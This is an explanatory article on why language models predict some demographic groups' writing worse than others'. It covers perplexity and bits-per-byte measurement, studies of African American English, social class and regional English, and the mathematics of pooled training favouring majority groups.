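# Uneven language model performance across demographic groups: when training on everyone's text hurts some groups

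## One model trained on many groups' text

A language model assigns a probability to each word that might come next in a text. Developers usually train a single model on many people's writing, and the model predicts some people's writing better than others'. These differences can correspond to race, age, gender, religion, class or region. A group's text may be scarce in the training data, it may be harder for any model to predict, or training on the other text may make the model worse at predicting it. Researchers need different experiments to tell these causes apart, and many published measurements can only show that a difference exists.

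### Next-token prediction and pooled training

Language models work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A tokenizer, the program that splits the text, might turn "This is preposterous!" into six tokens: "this", "is", "prepo", "ster", "ous" and "!" (Chang and Bergen, 2023, *Language Model Behavior*). At every position in a text, the model outputs a probability for each token in its vocabulary, which typically contains between 30,000 and 250,000 tokens.

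Training adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, so that the tokens that actually come next receive higher probabilities. It does this by reducing the loss, which at one position is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct token. A probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69, and a probability of 0.01 gives a loss of 4.61. The textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) gives the training objective as the plain average of these losses over all the tokens in a batch. Minimising that average is the same as making the training text as a whole as probable as possible, which statisticians call maximum likelihood estimation.

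In the simplest language models, maximum likelihood training means counting how often each word occurs. If "Chinese" occurs 400 times in a corpus of a million words, its estimated probability is 0.0004. Jurafsky and Martin point out that this estimate suits the corpus it came from but may be far off for another, where the word might hardly occur. Large neural models take account of thousands of preceding words and do something much more complex than counting, but they have the same objective and depend on their corpus in the same way.

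That corpus comes mainly from the web. C4, a filtered collection of English web pages with 156 billion tokens, seems to be largely patents, Wikipedia and news sites. Dolma, with three trillion tokens, also includes academic papers, code, books and social media. Jurafsky and Martin note that authors from the United States and other developed countries wrote a disproportionate share of such data.

In pooled training, developers combine all groups' text and train the model to minimise the average loss, without labelling the writer's group. Every token counts equally in the average, so a group's weight in training is its group share, the fraction of the training text that comes from that group. A group that wrote 2% of the tokens has a weight of 2%, however many people belong to it and however much they will later use the model.

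### Perplexity and bits per byte

The usual measure of how well a model predicts a text is perplexity:

perplexity = exp(average loss per token)

Lower perplexity is better, and a model that gave every correct token a probability of 1 would have a perplexity of 1. Jurafsky and Martin illustrate the measure with a language of three words: red, blue and green. A model that gives each word a probability of 1/3 has a loss of 1.10 on every token. Its perplexity is exp(1.10), or 3, which is the uncertainty of a choice among three equally likely words. A second model gives red a probability of 0.8 and the other two 0.1 each. On the text "red red red red blue", its loss is 0.22 on each red and 2.30 on blue, for an average of 0.64 and a perplexity of 1.89. On a text with four blues and one red, its perplexity is 6.6, worse than the first model's 3.

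Perplexity therefore depends on both the model and the text, and a single figure for a mixed body of text can hide differences among its parts. Developers commonly report perplexity on one undivided collection, so Magnusson, Bhagia and colleagues (2023) built *Paloma*, a benchmark that measures it separately on 546 domains of English and code.

Comparing perplexities becomes awkward when two models split text differently. Suppose that two models give a text of 1,000 bytes exactly the same probability, with a total loss of 700. One splits the text into 250 tokens, for an average loss of 2.8 and a perplexity of 16.4. The other splits it into 200 tokens, for an average loss of 3.5 and a perplexity of 33.1. The predictions are equally good and the second perplexity is twice the first. Researchers therefore often divide by the length of the text in bytes, which does not depend on the tokenizer.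 In the form that *Byte Language Models* (2026) gives:

bits per byte = (number of tokens ÷ number of bytes) × (average loss per token ÷ ln 2)

Dividing by ln 2 converts natural logarithms to bits. Both models in the example score 1.01 bits per byte. The correction can matter between groups even under a single model. If the tokenizer breaks one dialect's spellings into more pieces than standard spellings, the two groups' per-token losses are averaged over different numbers of tokens for the same amount of text.

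Bits per byte also has limits. In *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them*, Schaeffer and Koyejo (2026) considered untrained models that spread their probability evenly over the vocabulary. Although these models have learned nothing, their scores differ with the tokenizer, and on English web text a vocabulary of about 24,000 tokens scores best. They also examined one network that other researchers had trained with 85 different tokenizers. Across these models, the correlation between bits per byte and scores on four standard tests ranged from +0.02 to −0.30, whereas a close link would give a correlation near −1. Magnusson and colleagues recommend keeping the vocabulary fixed where possible and using bits per byte where it has to change. Both measures show how well the model predicts a person's writing, without directly showing whether that person gets useful answers.

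### Subpopulation shift

A distribution, in this setting, is an assignment of probabilities to all the texts that some source might produce. Distribution shift means that a model meets a different distribution in use from the one that supplied its training data. Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *WILDS*, a benchmark of such shifts, describe the training distribution as a mixture. For groups of writers the mixture is

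P(train) = q₁P₁ + q₂P₂ + … + qₖPₖ

where P₁ is the distribution of the first group's text, q₁ is that group's share, and the shares add up to 1. Subpopulation shift is the special case in which the components stay as they are and the weights change. Take two groups with shares of 90% and 10%. When a member of the smaller group uses the model, all the text comes from P₂, so the weights have moved from 0.9 and 0.1 to 0 and 1. A group with no text at all in the training data presents a different problem, which researchers call domain generalisation, as when a hospital applies a diagnostic model that developers trained on other hospitals' patients.

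A change in the components' weights does harm only if the model predicts some component less well than it could. This can happen because training optimises the average result, which can be good even when the result on a small component is bad. On a WILDS task of recognising toxic online comments, a standard classifier was right 92.2% of the time on average but 56.0% of the time on the worst-served demographic subpopulation. *Distributionally Robust Language Modeling* (Oren, Sagawa and colleagues, 2019) applied the same framework to language models, with restaurant reviews as the small component of a corpus that was mostly news.

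### Demographic groups and varieties of language

In this research, a demographic group is a set of people who share an age band, gender, religion, race, class or region. Text scraped from the web seldom comes with these details about its author, so researchers often study a variety of language instead. *The Sociolinguistic Foundations of Language Modeling* (Grieve, Bartl and colleagues, 2024) defines a variety as a population of texts distinguished by who produced them, in what situation, and when. Dialects differ by the social background of the people who produce them, and registers differ by situation, such as a phone call, a legal contract or a forum post. On this account, every language model is a model of the variety its corpus represents, whether or not the developers know which one.

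The variety discussed most often is African American English (AAE), which has its own grammatical rules and vocabulary. Some authors call it African American Language or African American Vernacular English (AAVE). Its features include "finna", an auxiliary verb for the immediate future. AAE is an imperfect stand-in for a racial group, because *Demographic Dialectal Variation in Social Media* (2016) notes that many African Americans do not speak it and some of its speakers are not African American. *Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger* (2025) also describes AAVE as a single term for many dialects, which vary with region, gender and patterns of migration.

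The group labels on the data are also approximate. Paloma includes one set of tweets for African American English and one for White-aligned English, which an automatic procedure sorted using the tweets' locations and census statistics. Perplexity on the first set is evidence of how well the model predicts text common where many African Americans live. It is weaker evidence of how well the model serves any particular African American, who may write quite differently in a job application than in a tweet. Register can also confound comparisons between groups. If the young people in a dataset mostly wrote chat messages and the old people mostly wrote letters, a difference in perplexity between them might have little to do with age.

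### Three comparisons

The colour language can again help separate three easily confused questions. Suppose one group of writers uses red 80% of the time and blue and green 10% each, while a second group uses blue 80% and red and green 10% each. The first group wrote 90% of the training text. A pooled model that reproduces the overall frequencies gives red a probability of 0.73, blue 0.17 and green 0.10.

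| Question about the second group | Models to train | Text to test on | Perplexity in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the model serve it worse than the first group? | One pooled model | Both groups' text | 5.36 against 1.93 |
| Does the model serve it worse than a model without the first group's text would? | A pooled model, and one trained on the second group's text alone | The second group's text | 5.36 against 1.89 |
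| Would information about the writer's group help it? | A model with group labels, and one without | The second group's text | 1.89 against 5.36 |

Here all three comparisons point the same way. With real text they need not.

The performance gap is the difference between one model's loss on two groups' text. It is the easiest of the three to measure, since it takes only one finished model and a sample of text from each group. It is also the hardest to interpret, because the two samples may differ in difficulty. If a third group used the three colours equally often, no model could get below a perplexity of 3 on its text, even a model trained on nothing else. Loss would therefore be higher for this group than for the red-writing group even without pooling. Differences in how the text was collected and cleaned can matter even more. Magnusson and colleagues found that the same model had a perplexity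 of 14 on academic papers in one collection and 391,171 on arXiv papers in another, although the two collections cover overlapping material.

Pooling harms a group to the extent that a model trained on everyone's text does worse on that group than a model trained on the group's text alone. To measure this harm, researchers need to keep the test text fixed and change the training data. Koh and colleagues argue for this design with the example of software that finds wheat heads in photographs. Densely planted wheat is harder for any system, so a drop in accuracy on dense fields exaggerates the effect of having trained on other fields. Only a comparison with a system trained on the dense fields removes the exaggeration. A like-for-like test would need a corpus of the group's own text as large as the whole pool, and small groups rarely have that much. Removing everyone else's text also shrinks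 the training set. The resulting comparison is still the right way to test whether the other text helps or harms the group, but it does not show how well a model would do if trained on a corpus of the group's own writing as large as the pool.

Pooling can also help a group. If the blue-writing group had left only five words, all of them blue, a counting model trained on those words alone would give red a probability of zero, and its loss at the next red would be infinite. The pooled model would do far better. Pooling can help real groups in a similar way, because their writing shares most of its grammar and vocabulary with everyone else's. A pooled model can therefore serve a group worse than it serves other groups, but still better than a model trained only on that group's text would.

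Still, people often treat a performance gap as evidence that pooling hurts a group, partly because explanations of gaps tend to start from the make-up of the training data. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (Ziems, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) defines quality-of-service harms as disparities in a model's usefulness to different sociodemographic groups, and traces them to data that over-represents native English speakers from wealthy Western countries. Grieve and colleagues likewise expect a model to process a group's language less accurately when the training data under-represents it. Both explanations are plausible, but having too little of one group's text is a different problem from having too much of another's, and the two need different remedies. If the only problem is too little text, deleting the majority's text would leave the minority worse off.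 Experiments that change the training mixture give direct evidence that other text can do harm. In one, Oren and colleagues saw perplexity on restaurant reviews rise from 32 to 43 when news made up most of the training data.

Testing whether group information helps requires comparing a model that receives the writer's group, as an input or through group-specific parameters, with an otherwise identical model that does not. Researchers have tried this on Reddit text with the writer's age, gender, religion and location. The benefit depends on how much can already be inferred without the label. The colour model has no context, but a real language model has the preceding words, and a few sentences of dialect may provide most of the information a label would. The results also have to be broken down by group. Suriyakumar, Ghassemi and Ustun (2022), in *When Personalization Harms Performance*, propose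 that every group should do at least as well with its own label as it would under a model without labels or with any other group's label. A model can fail this test while improving on average. When they added sex and age group to a sleep apnea screening model, the overall error fell from 20.4% to 19.4%, but the error for women over 60 rose from 19.3% to 21.9%.

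## Whose text is predicted worse, and how far the measurements can be trusted

Most published comparisons between groups measure the performance gap. Researchers have found higher loss on African American English, on Indian and Hong Kong English, and on the lines of lower-class television characters. They have also found exceptions to the expected pattern, in which groups with a small share of the training text have high loss. These results all concern text that a group's members wrote or spoke. Chang and Bergen describe separate findings on text that mentions a group, which people outside the group may have written. For example, models give low probabilities to sentences containing "AAPI" or "pagan".

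### Tweets in African American English

Much of the evidence on AAE rests on one collection of tweets, which Su Lin Blodgett, Lisa Green and Brendan O'Connor built for *Demographic Dialectal Variation in Social Media*. They started with 16 billion public tweets from 2013. About 90 million of these had coordinates inside a US census block group, an area that typically has 600 to 3,000 residents. Dropping retweets, promotional messages and accounts with 1,000 or more followers left 59.2 million tweets from 2.8 million users. They then assigned each user the average racial make-up of the block groups that user had tweeted from.

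Location is a weak guide to how someone writes, so Blodgett and colleagues also used the words in people's tweets. They fitted a statistical model with four word distributions, one each for the categories African American, white, Hispanic and Asian. Fitting starts from the assumption that a user draws on the four in roughly the proportions of the local population, then shifts each message towards the distributions that best account for its words. If the model attributed at least 80% of a user's words to the African American distribution, that user's tweets could enter the African American-aligned corpus of 830,000 tweets. The same rule produced a white-aligned corpus of 7.3 million.

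This procedure selects people partly by how they write. The first corpus probably leaves out African Americans who tweet in standard English or use AAE only occasionally. The two corpora therefore probably differ more than the writing of Black and white Twitter users in general, so a gap in model performance between them is likely to overstate the racial gap.

*Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022), a benchmark usually known as HELM, compared 30 models under uniform conditions and found a large gap on these tweets. The best model on them, Meta's OPT with 175 billion parameters, scored 1.506 bits per byte on the white-aligned text and 2.114 on the AAE text, a difference of about 61 bits over a 100-byte tweet. Every model scored above 2.0 on AAE, and almost every model scored below 1.9 on the white-aligned text. DeepMind's Gopher models had shown a gap on the same corpus a year earlier.

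Spelling may account for part of the gap. Blodgett and colleagues checked the words most typical of each corpus against a dictionary of 627,685 words. The dictionary lacked 79.1% of the words typical of the African American-aligned text, compared with 58.2% for the white-aligned text. Many of the missing words from the African American-aligned text are shortenings, such as "dnt", or spellings that follow pronunciation, such as "iont" for "I don't" and "talmbout" for "talking about".

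Bits per byte removes the effect of how a tokenizer splits such words, but it is sensitive to their length. "Talking about" takes 13 bytes and "talmbout" takes 8. If a model needs 13 bits to encode each, it scores 1.0 bits per byte on the standard spelling and 1.6 on "talmbout". A group that abbreviates more can therefore get a worse score even when its messages as a whole are no harder to predict. The HELM figures do not separate this effect from any difficulty with the grammar of AAE.

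Variable spelling also makes text harder for any model to predict. If a group's writers use "don't" half the time and "dnt" the other half, even a perfect model has an average loss of one bit on the choice, compared with zero for a group that always writes "don't".

### Text that is harder for any model

A model's average loss on a group's text is the sum of two parts:

loss = lowest loss that any model could reach + the model's shortfall

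The first part is the entropy of the group's text, which measures how unpredictable the text is. The second part, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the model's probabilities are from the true ones. Only the second part reflects how well the model has learned the group's language.

Suppose that at some point in a text, writers in group A choose evenly among four words and writers in group B choose evenly among eight. For each group, a model spreads 90% of its probability evenly over those words and puts the other 10% on words that nobody in the group would use. Its loss is ln 4 + ln(1/0.9) = 1.49 for A and ln 8 + ln(1/0.9) = 2.18 for B. Writers in a third group, C, also choose among four words, but the model puts only 45% of its probability on those words.

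| Group | Lowest possible perplexity | Model's perplexity | Model's shortfall in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4.0 | 4.4 | 0.11 |
| B | 8.0 | 8.9 | 0.11 |
| C | 4.0 | 8.9 | 0.80 |

The model's perplexity is twice as high on group B's text as on group A's, although it is equally close to the best possible on both. B and C have the same perplexity, but a better model could lower it much only for C. Nobody knows the lowest possible loss for real text, so the training method of Oren and colleagues subtracts an estimate of it from each group's loss before comparing groups.

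Answers from human readers give some idea of how predictable a group's language is. In *Sociolectal Analysis of Pretrained Language Models*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2021) used data from 307 people who filled in the missing last word of short sentences and reported their age, gender, education and race. For "After waiting three hours, Cal whined and started to ___", half the people wrote "cry", while a language model's top prediction was "run". The researchers divided the participants into 16 groups and tested 17 models, including GPT-2 and several BERT-type models, which learn by filling in masked words. They recorded how often a model's top prediction was among a group's most common answers. The gap in this rate between the best- and worst-predicted groups ranged from 3.6 percentage points for the largest GPT-2 to 10.0 for a small model called ELECTRA.

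The models matched the answers of young non-white men worst overall, which Zhang and colleagues interpret as a bias in the models. Some of the difference may lie in the answers themselves. The researchers also measured, without using a language model, how often people gave the most common answer across all participants, and the group averages ranged from 58.1% to 75.4%. Anyone who always guessed the most common answer would do worse on the groups with lower averages. The groups are also tiny. The highest of those averages comes from two people and the lowest from three, and only 47 of the participants were non-white, spread over eight groups. The models also matched older white participants poorly, although 256 of the participants were white and text by white writers is common in English training data.

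### Social class in television dialogue

Class is harder to study than age or gender, because few collections of text record it. For *Classist Tools*, Cercas Curry, Talat and colleagues (2024) collected 95,000 utterances from 19 television shows and films, and labelled each show or film by the class, race and region of its main characters. They converted each sentence to lower case, removed its punctuation, and measured the perplexity of three models on it.

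In the American shows, mean perplexity was 329 for lower-class Black characters and 260 for middle- to upper-class Black characters. For white characters it was 275 for the lower class, 229 for the middle class and 206 for the middle to upper class. The researchers conclude that lower status leads to higher perplexity, but upper-class white characters had a mean of 302, higher than that of lower-class white characters.

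The list of shows helps explain the exception. *Arrested Development* is the only American show labelled "upper" and "white", *Big Little Lies* is the only one labelled "middle" and "white", and *The Fresh Prince of Bel-Air* supplies all the middle- to upper-class Black dialogue. Even with thousands of sentences from each script, a comparison of classes is therefore largely a comparison of individual scripts, which differ in plot, humour and genre. Perplexity also varied widely within each class. For one model, Mistral-7B, the lower-class mean was 295 and the standard deviation was 690, so a few very unexpected lines can change an average substantially.

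Cercas Curry and colleagues could not reliably match lines to characters, and they expect doing so would strengthen the pattern. They also cite research that found important similarities between television dialogue and real conversation. Even so, the study is better evidence that perplexity differs among scripts than that it varies with class.

### English in different countries

Dunn, Adams and Tayyar Madabushi (2024), in *Pre-Trained Language Models Represent Some Geographic Populations Better Than Others*, controlled more carefully for topic and genre. They used only English-language tweets posted within 25 kilometres of one of 927 airports. They chose 250 common words, such as "money", "family" and "school", and assembled 86,186 samples from 130 countries, each containing one tweet for every word. They scored the samples with small models from two families, OPT and BLOOM, and standardised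 the results so that 0 is the average and 1 is one standard deviation worse.

With the largest OPT model tested, which has 2.7 billion parameters, the United States scored −1.17 and the United Kingdom −0.84, while India scored 1.06 and Malaysia 1.38. HELM found a partly similar order in a collection of English texts from four regions. The models it tested did best on American text, only slightly worse on East African text, and clearly worse on Indian and Hong Kong text. Loss in the same collection was also slightly but consistently higher for women than for men.

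A country's population does not explain its score. Ireland has about a fifth of Australia's population but scored better (−0.61 against −0.23). Under the largest BLOOM model, Argentina, Spain and Mongolia all did better than Australia. Dunn and colleagues found no clear relationship between perplexity and population, income per head or international air travel. These results do not rule out an effect of group share, because population is a poor substitute for each country's share of the training text, which nobody knows.

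Perplexity by place was closely correlated between the two model families, mostly in the upper 0.80s, although they were trained on different data. Dunn and colleagues infer that both families share a geographic skew. Differences in the tweets themselves would produce the same correlation. The tweets were matched on keywords, but the rest of their content could vary, and the researchers note that unfamiliar place names or local references could raise perplexity as much as unfamiliar grammar could.

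Local references complicate the measurement, but they also matter in themselves because people ask chatbots about local things. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a study in which models correctly answered 79% of questions about everyday culture in the United States and 12% of those about Ethiopia. A model that lacks knowledge of a place may serve its residents badly even if it handles their English well.

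### The same message in two dialects

Comparing two versions of one message keeps the topic nearly constant. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) did this with 17,479 tweets from the Blodgett collection. Google's Gemini 3 Flash rewrote each tweet in standard American English, and three native AAE speakers checked 2,000 of the pairs. The researchers split each version into an opening and a continuation, then used six open models with 14 to 70 billion parameters to measure how probable each continuation was after an opening in the same dialect and after one in the other dialect.

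All six models favoured the standard continuation even after an AAE opening. After "But I ain't doing no dishes", for example, five of the six chose "I'm going to stay in my room" over "Imma stay in my room". Grammatical constructions, above all double negatives such as "ain't nobody", had the strongest effect. This preference for standard English is better evidence than the gap between the two tweet corpora, because a difference in subject matter cannot explain it.

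One confound remains, since people wrote the AAE versions and a language model wrote the standard ones. Machine-written text can be unusually easy for a language model to predict. Arora, Karimi and Flek (2025), in *Exploring Robustness of LLMs to Paraphrasing Based on Sociodemographic Factors*, had Llama 2 rewrite short passages in the supposed styles of different ages and genders. Llama 2's perplexity fell from 47 on the originals to between 19 and 34 on the rewrites. GPT-2's perplexity rose on the same rewrites, so the advantage may occur only when a model scores text it wrote. The problem is less serious in the tweet experiment because Gemini did not score its own translations, although one of the six models, Gemma 3, comes from the same developer.

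### From higher loss to worse answers

Higher loss on a group's text matters most if the group also gets worse answers. HELM found that bits per byte predicted task accuracy poorly across model families. OPT and BLOOM were among the best at predicting tweets and regional Englishes, but OpenAI's text-davinci-002, which was further trained to follow instructions, was more accurate on most tasks. HELM's result comes from comparing different models, whereas testing for a demographic gap requires comparing one model's answers to questions in different dialects.

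Pan, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing Dialectical Biases in LLMs for Knowledge and Reasoning Benchmarks*, made that comparison on three sets of multiple-choice questions. A program called Multi-VALUE applied grammatical rules to turn standard American English into six other varieties. "She is always studying", for example, became "She always be studying" in AAE. Three models answered both versions: Gemma 2B, Mistral 7B and GPT-4o-mini. The researchers also measured the perplexity of the questions with a separate open model. On the science questions, the results line up well:

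| Variety of English | Perplexity of the questions | Mistral 7B accuracy (%) | GPT-4o-mini accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard American | about 47 | 96.6 | 97.7 |
| Chicano | 94 | 96.6 | 97.6 |
| Appalachian | 153 | 96.4 | 97.2 |
| Southern | 224 | 96.3 | 97.2 |
| African American | 241 | 96.1 | 97.0 |
| Indian | 493 | 95.8 | 96.5 |
| Singaporean | 1,196 | 94.7 | 96.1 |

The order is almost the same in every column, but the sizes of the differences vary widely. Perplexity on the Singaporean versions was 25 times as high as on the originals, but GPT-4o-mini lost only 1.6 percentage points of accuracy. A model can assign a very low probability to a sentence's wording and still interpret it correctly. These questions were also easy, and most came with supporting text, which the program left in standard English.

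Pan and colleagues report falls in accuracy of up to 20%, but that figure counts only the questions that a model had answered correctly in standard English, which exaggerates the harm. Gemma 2B answered 34.1% of the questions correctly on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge with four options per question, so it was not far above guessing. When the questions were rewritten in Singaporean English, it lost about 22% of its correct answers but gained about as many on questions it had previously got wrong, so its overall accuracy was still 34.1%. Any rewording would change some of the answers of a model that is often guessing. Over all questions, the largest fall for any model and variety of English was 5.6 percentage points, for Mistral 7B on Singaporean English versions of questions that people had typed into Google.

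The rewriting rules may also misrepresent the dialects. One rule replaces "you" with "y'all" and produced "can y'all drive with a beer in texas", though "y'all" is normally plural and the question is about any single driver. Another turned "is there a difference" into "is it a difference". Pan and colleagues examined these two rules and a third, which drops "is" or "are" before a noun. They looked at questions that a model had answered correctly in standard English and to which one of the three rules applied. In the American dialects, a single one of them accounted for 64% to 85% of the accuracy lost on these questions.

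Such errors could exaggerate the measured harm, but rules can also miss much of what makes real dialect difficult. *Assessing Dialect Fairness and Robustness of Large Language Models in Reasoning Tasks* (2024) avoided both problems by hiring AAE speakers to rewrite more than 1,200 problems in mathematics, logic and programming. On average, accuracy fell by more than 10% relative to the standard versions (a 10% drop would take a score of 80% to 72%). This is the more convincing of the two estimates for AAE, although developers have since replaced the models tested.

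A model can also have lower perplexity on text that it handles less accurately. In the experiment by Arora and colleagues, Llama 2 answered 57.9% of questions about social situations correctly in their original wording and 54.6% in the style that it had produced for people under 20. GPT-2's perplexity was much higher on that style than on the originals, but Llama 2's was lower. When the researchers put two worked examples in the prompt, the accuracy gap shrank from 3.3 points to 0.7, so part of the loss may disappear once the prompt shows what kind of answer is expected.

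### Closed models and recent models

Computing perplexity requires the probability that a model gives to every token of a given text. Anyone can obtain these probabilities from an open model, but for a closed model, their availability depends on the developer's interface. HELM had enough access in 2022 to score closed models, including one from Anthropic with 52 billion parameters. Dunn and colleagues write that their method also works for closed models, but it needs this kind of access. An interface that returns only the model's answers is not enough, and one that lists the few most probable next tokens would often omit the dialect words that matter most, because the model gives them low probabilities.

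Even with full access, a chatbot's perplexity is hard to interpret, because training a model to be an assistant changes its predictions. Cercas Curry and colleagues tested Mistral-7B and Zephyr-7B, a version of Mistral-7B trained as an assistant. Zephyr's mean perplexity was 36% to 47% higher than Mistral's for every class of character. The extra training made the model worse at predicting television dialogue in general, which is little evidence of how well Zephyr would understand a lower-class user.

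Studies of closed models have therefore mostly examined their behaviour. De Timmerman, Demeester and Lefever (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Models on conversational African American English*, used 100 excerpts from recorded interviews with AAE speakers. The models had to detect five grammatical features of AAE and, separately, write the next turn of the conversation. With its reasoning mode on, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.91 on detection, where 1 means no misses and no false alarms. GPT-4.1 mini scored 0.65. Both wrote less AAE than the human speakers did, and Gemini wrote the least with reasoning on.

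*Evaluating the Usage of African-American Vernacular English in Large Language Models* (2026) adds that models can use the wrong mix of AAE features as well as the wrong amount. GPT-4o, Llama and Gemma all used too few double negatives, while Llama and Gemma used "ain't" more often than people did in one of the comparisons. Writing less AAE may not be a failure, however, since De Timmerman and colleagues cite research in which AAE-speaking evaluators liked chatbots less when the chatbots used more features of the dialect.

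The newest frontier models in these studies date from 2025. Li and de Wynter (2026), in *The Hrunting of AI*, asked Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-5-mini and GPT-4.1 to respond to 1,000 prompts in each of several dialects and had native speakers judge the responses. The speakers rated at least 95% of them as good in both AAE and Yorkshire English, compared with 53% to 71% in Geordie, the dialect of Newcastle, and 29% to 58% in Cornish English.

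By this measure, AAE is among the better-served dialects. It also has far more speakers than the others, over 30 million by Li and de Wynter's estimate, against roughly 800,000 for Geordie and at most 570,000 for Cornish English. The low scores for the smaller dialects are consistent with a shortage of training text, though the researchers could not measure that directly. The judges agreed with one another much less about Cornish English (an agreement score of 0.51) than about AAE (0.98), so the Cornish ratings are a less reliable guide to response quality.

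## Why minimising average loss favours the majority

The average loss that pooled training minimises is a sum over the groups:

pooled loss = q₁L₁ + q₂L₂ + … + qₖLₖ

where q₁ is the first group's share and L₁ is the model's average loss on that group's text. If a group wrote 10% of the text, cutting its loss by 0.1 lowers the pooled loss by only 0.01. A rise of about 0.011 in everyone else's loss would cancel the improvement.

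Each group's share of the text also determines its weight in each training step. Training changes the parameters according to the gradient, a list of slopes showing how fast the loss changes with each parameter. The gradient of the pooled loss is the sum of the groups' gradients, each multiplied by the group's share, and it is zero at the minimum. With shares of 90% and 10%, the small group's gradient at that point is nine times as steep as the large group's, in the opposite direction. A small change to the parameters could help the small group nine times as much per token as it would hurt the large group, but it would not lower the average loss, because the large group has nine times as much text.

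In *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018) use the term "representation disparity" for when a model has low average loss but high loss on a minority group. They also show that the disparity can grow when developers retrain a model on its current users' data. In one simulation, two groups began with 1,000 users each and a classifier that was about equally accurate for both. Chance errors drove away slightly more users from one group, so the retrained classifier fitted the larger group better, and more users left the smaller one. After 500 rounds, that group had almost disappeared from the data.

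### One word and two groups

Suppose that after "a can of", writers in group A continue with "soda" with probability 0.9 and "pop" with probability 0.1. Writers in group B do the reverse. Group A wrote 90% of the text, so the overall frequency of "soda" is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82.

| Training | Probability of "soda" | Perplexity for A | Perplexity for B | Average loss, weighted by share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
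| Pooled | 0.82 | 1.42 | 4.77 | 0.47 |
| Equal weight for each group | 0.50 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 0.69 |
| With a group label | 0.90 for A, 0.10 for B | 1.38 | 1.38 | 0.33 |

The two groups are equally predictable, since a model that is told the group reaches a perplexity of 1.38 on both. Pooling barely raises A's perplexity but more than triples B's. More text in the same proportions would not help, because the estimate would stay at 0.82. Oren and colleagues make the same point about maximum likelihood training, which can do badly on a rare component however much training data there is.

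Equal weights close the gap between the groups but raise the average loss and leave both groups well short of 1.38. Distributionally robust optimisation, which minimises the worst group's loss, would also give 0.5 in this example. Only the label improves the result for both groups.

### How quickly a text reveals its writer

A model that sees earlier text can partly infer the writer's group. Given unlimited data and capacity and perfect optimisation, the lowest average loss on whole texts comes from a model that reproduces the training mixture, q₁P₁ + q₂P₂ + … + qₖPₖ. Here each P is an ideal model of one group's writing, and the shares are shares of documents. None of the terms can be negative, so the mixture gives any text at least the group's share times the probability that the group's own model gives it. Taking minus the logarithm of both sides gives

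mixture's total loss ≤ group model's total loss + ln(1/share)

For a group with a 10% share, the extra loss is at most ln 10, or 2.3 nats, over the whole document. A nat is the unit of loss when using natural logarithms. The limit rises slowly as the share falls, to 4.6 nats at 1% and 6.9 nats at 0.1%. Koolen and de Rooij (2013), in *Universal Codes from Switching Strategies*, prove that this limit holds for every text, with no assumption about where the text came from.

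The extra loss stays small because the mixture shifts weight toward the writer's group as the document goes on. Hutter's *Optimality of Universal Bayesian Sequence Prediction for General Loss and Alphabet* gives the update rule. Each group's weight starts at its share. After every word, the mixture multiplies each weight by the probability that group's model gave the word, then rescales the weights to add up to 1. The table follows a writer from group B who chooses "pop" four times in one document.

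| Use of "pop" | Weight on group B beforehand | Probability given to "pop" | Loss above group B's own model (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.10 | 0.18 | 1.61 |
| Second | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.59 |
| Third | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.09 |
| Fourth | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.01 |

The extra losses add up to 2.30 nats, and further uses of "pop" would add almost nothing. Koolen and de Rooij contrast this with an "elementwise" mixture, which resets the weights to the original shares at every word. Such a model would lose 1.61 nats each time the writer used "pop".

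Missing group information therefore matters most in short texts and at the start of long ones. An extra 2.3 nats can raise perplexity by 26% over a ten-token search query, but by only 0.2% over a 1,000-token essay. Writers also differ in continuous traits, which take longer to learn than membership in one of a few groups. *E-Values, Bayes Risk, Dual Role of Markov's Inequality* (2026) cites a result by Barron and Clarke that, for sources varying along d continuous dimensions, the expected extra loss over n tokens is roughly (d/2) ln n. Ten such dimensions would add about 35 nats over 1,000 tokens, or a still modest 0.035 per token.

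Some measured differences are too large for a missing group label to explain. On the tweets in the HELM benchmark, the best model needed about 61 more bits per 100 bytes for AAE than for white-aligned text. Even if only one training document in a million were written in AAE, an ideal mixture would lose at most 13.8 nats, or 20 bits, by not knowing the group. The rest of the gap must come from text that is harder to predict or from a model that falls short of the ideal mixture. The same reasoning applies to the restaurant reviews of Oren and colleagues, where training on 90% news raised the loss by 0.30 nats per token. An ideal mixture would lose that much only if the sentences averaged fewer than eight tokens.

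### What a group label is worth

If an ideal model receives the writer's group, it can use that group's distribution from the first word. The loss it saves on a text is the logarithm of the ratio between the group model's probability and the mixture's. Averaged over all groups and their texts, the saving is

average gain = Σ share × E[ln(P_group(text) ÷ P(text))]

where the expectation E is over that group's own texts. This quantity is the mutual information between group and text, which measures how much learning one of them reduces uncertainty about the other. In the "soda" example, the label saves 0.025 nats for group A and 1.238 for group B, for a weighted average of 0.146. If both groups used the two words equally often, the word would reveal nothing about the group and the label would save nothing.

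The mutual information between a document and its group label cannot exceed the initial uncertainty about the group, which is 0.325 nats for a 90/10 split. The label can therefore reduce an ideal model's total loss by at most 0.325 nats per document on average, however long the documents are.

A small average gain can still matter to a small group. In the one-word example, group B wrote 10% of the text but receives 85% of the average gain. A real model may also gain more than the mutual information if the label helps it with something it has failed to learn from the text.

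### Limited capacity

The ln(1/share) limit assumes that the mixture contains an accurate model of the group's language. When the mixture contains only an approximation, Hutter bounds the expected extra loss by ln(1/share) plus the divergence between the approximation and the group's true distribution. The divergence can grow with every token, so a large, lasting loss has to come from that term. A model may predict a group's language inaccurately because it has too few parameters, because it was trained on too little of the group's text, or because training has not found the best parameters.

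Suppose a model has room to learn one more pattern. A pattern from group A's writing would reduce A's loss by 0.02 per token, and one from group B's writing would reduce B's loss by 0.10. If A wrote 90% of the training text and B wrote 10%, A's pattern would lower the average loss by 0.018 and B's would lower it by 0.010. Minimising average loss therefore favours A's pattern, although B's pattern would reduce B's loss five times as much as A's pattern would reduce A's.

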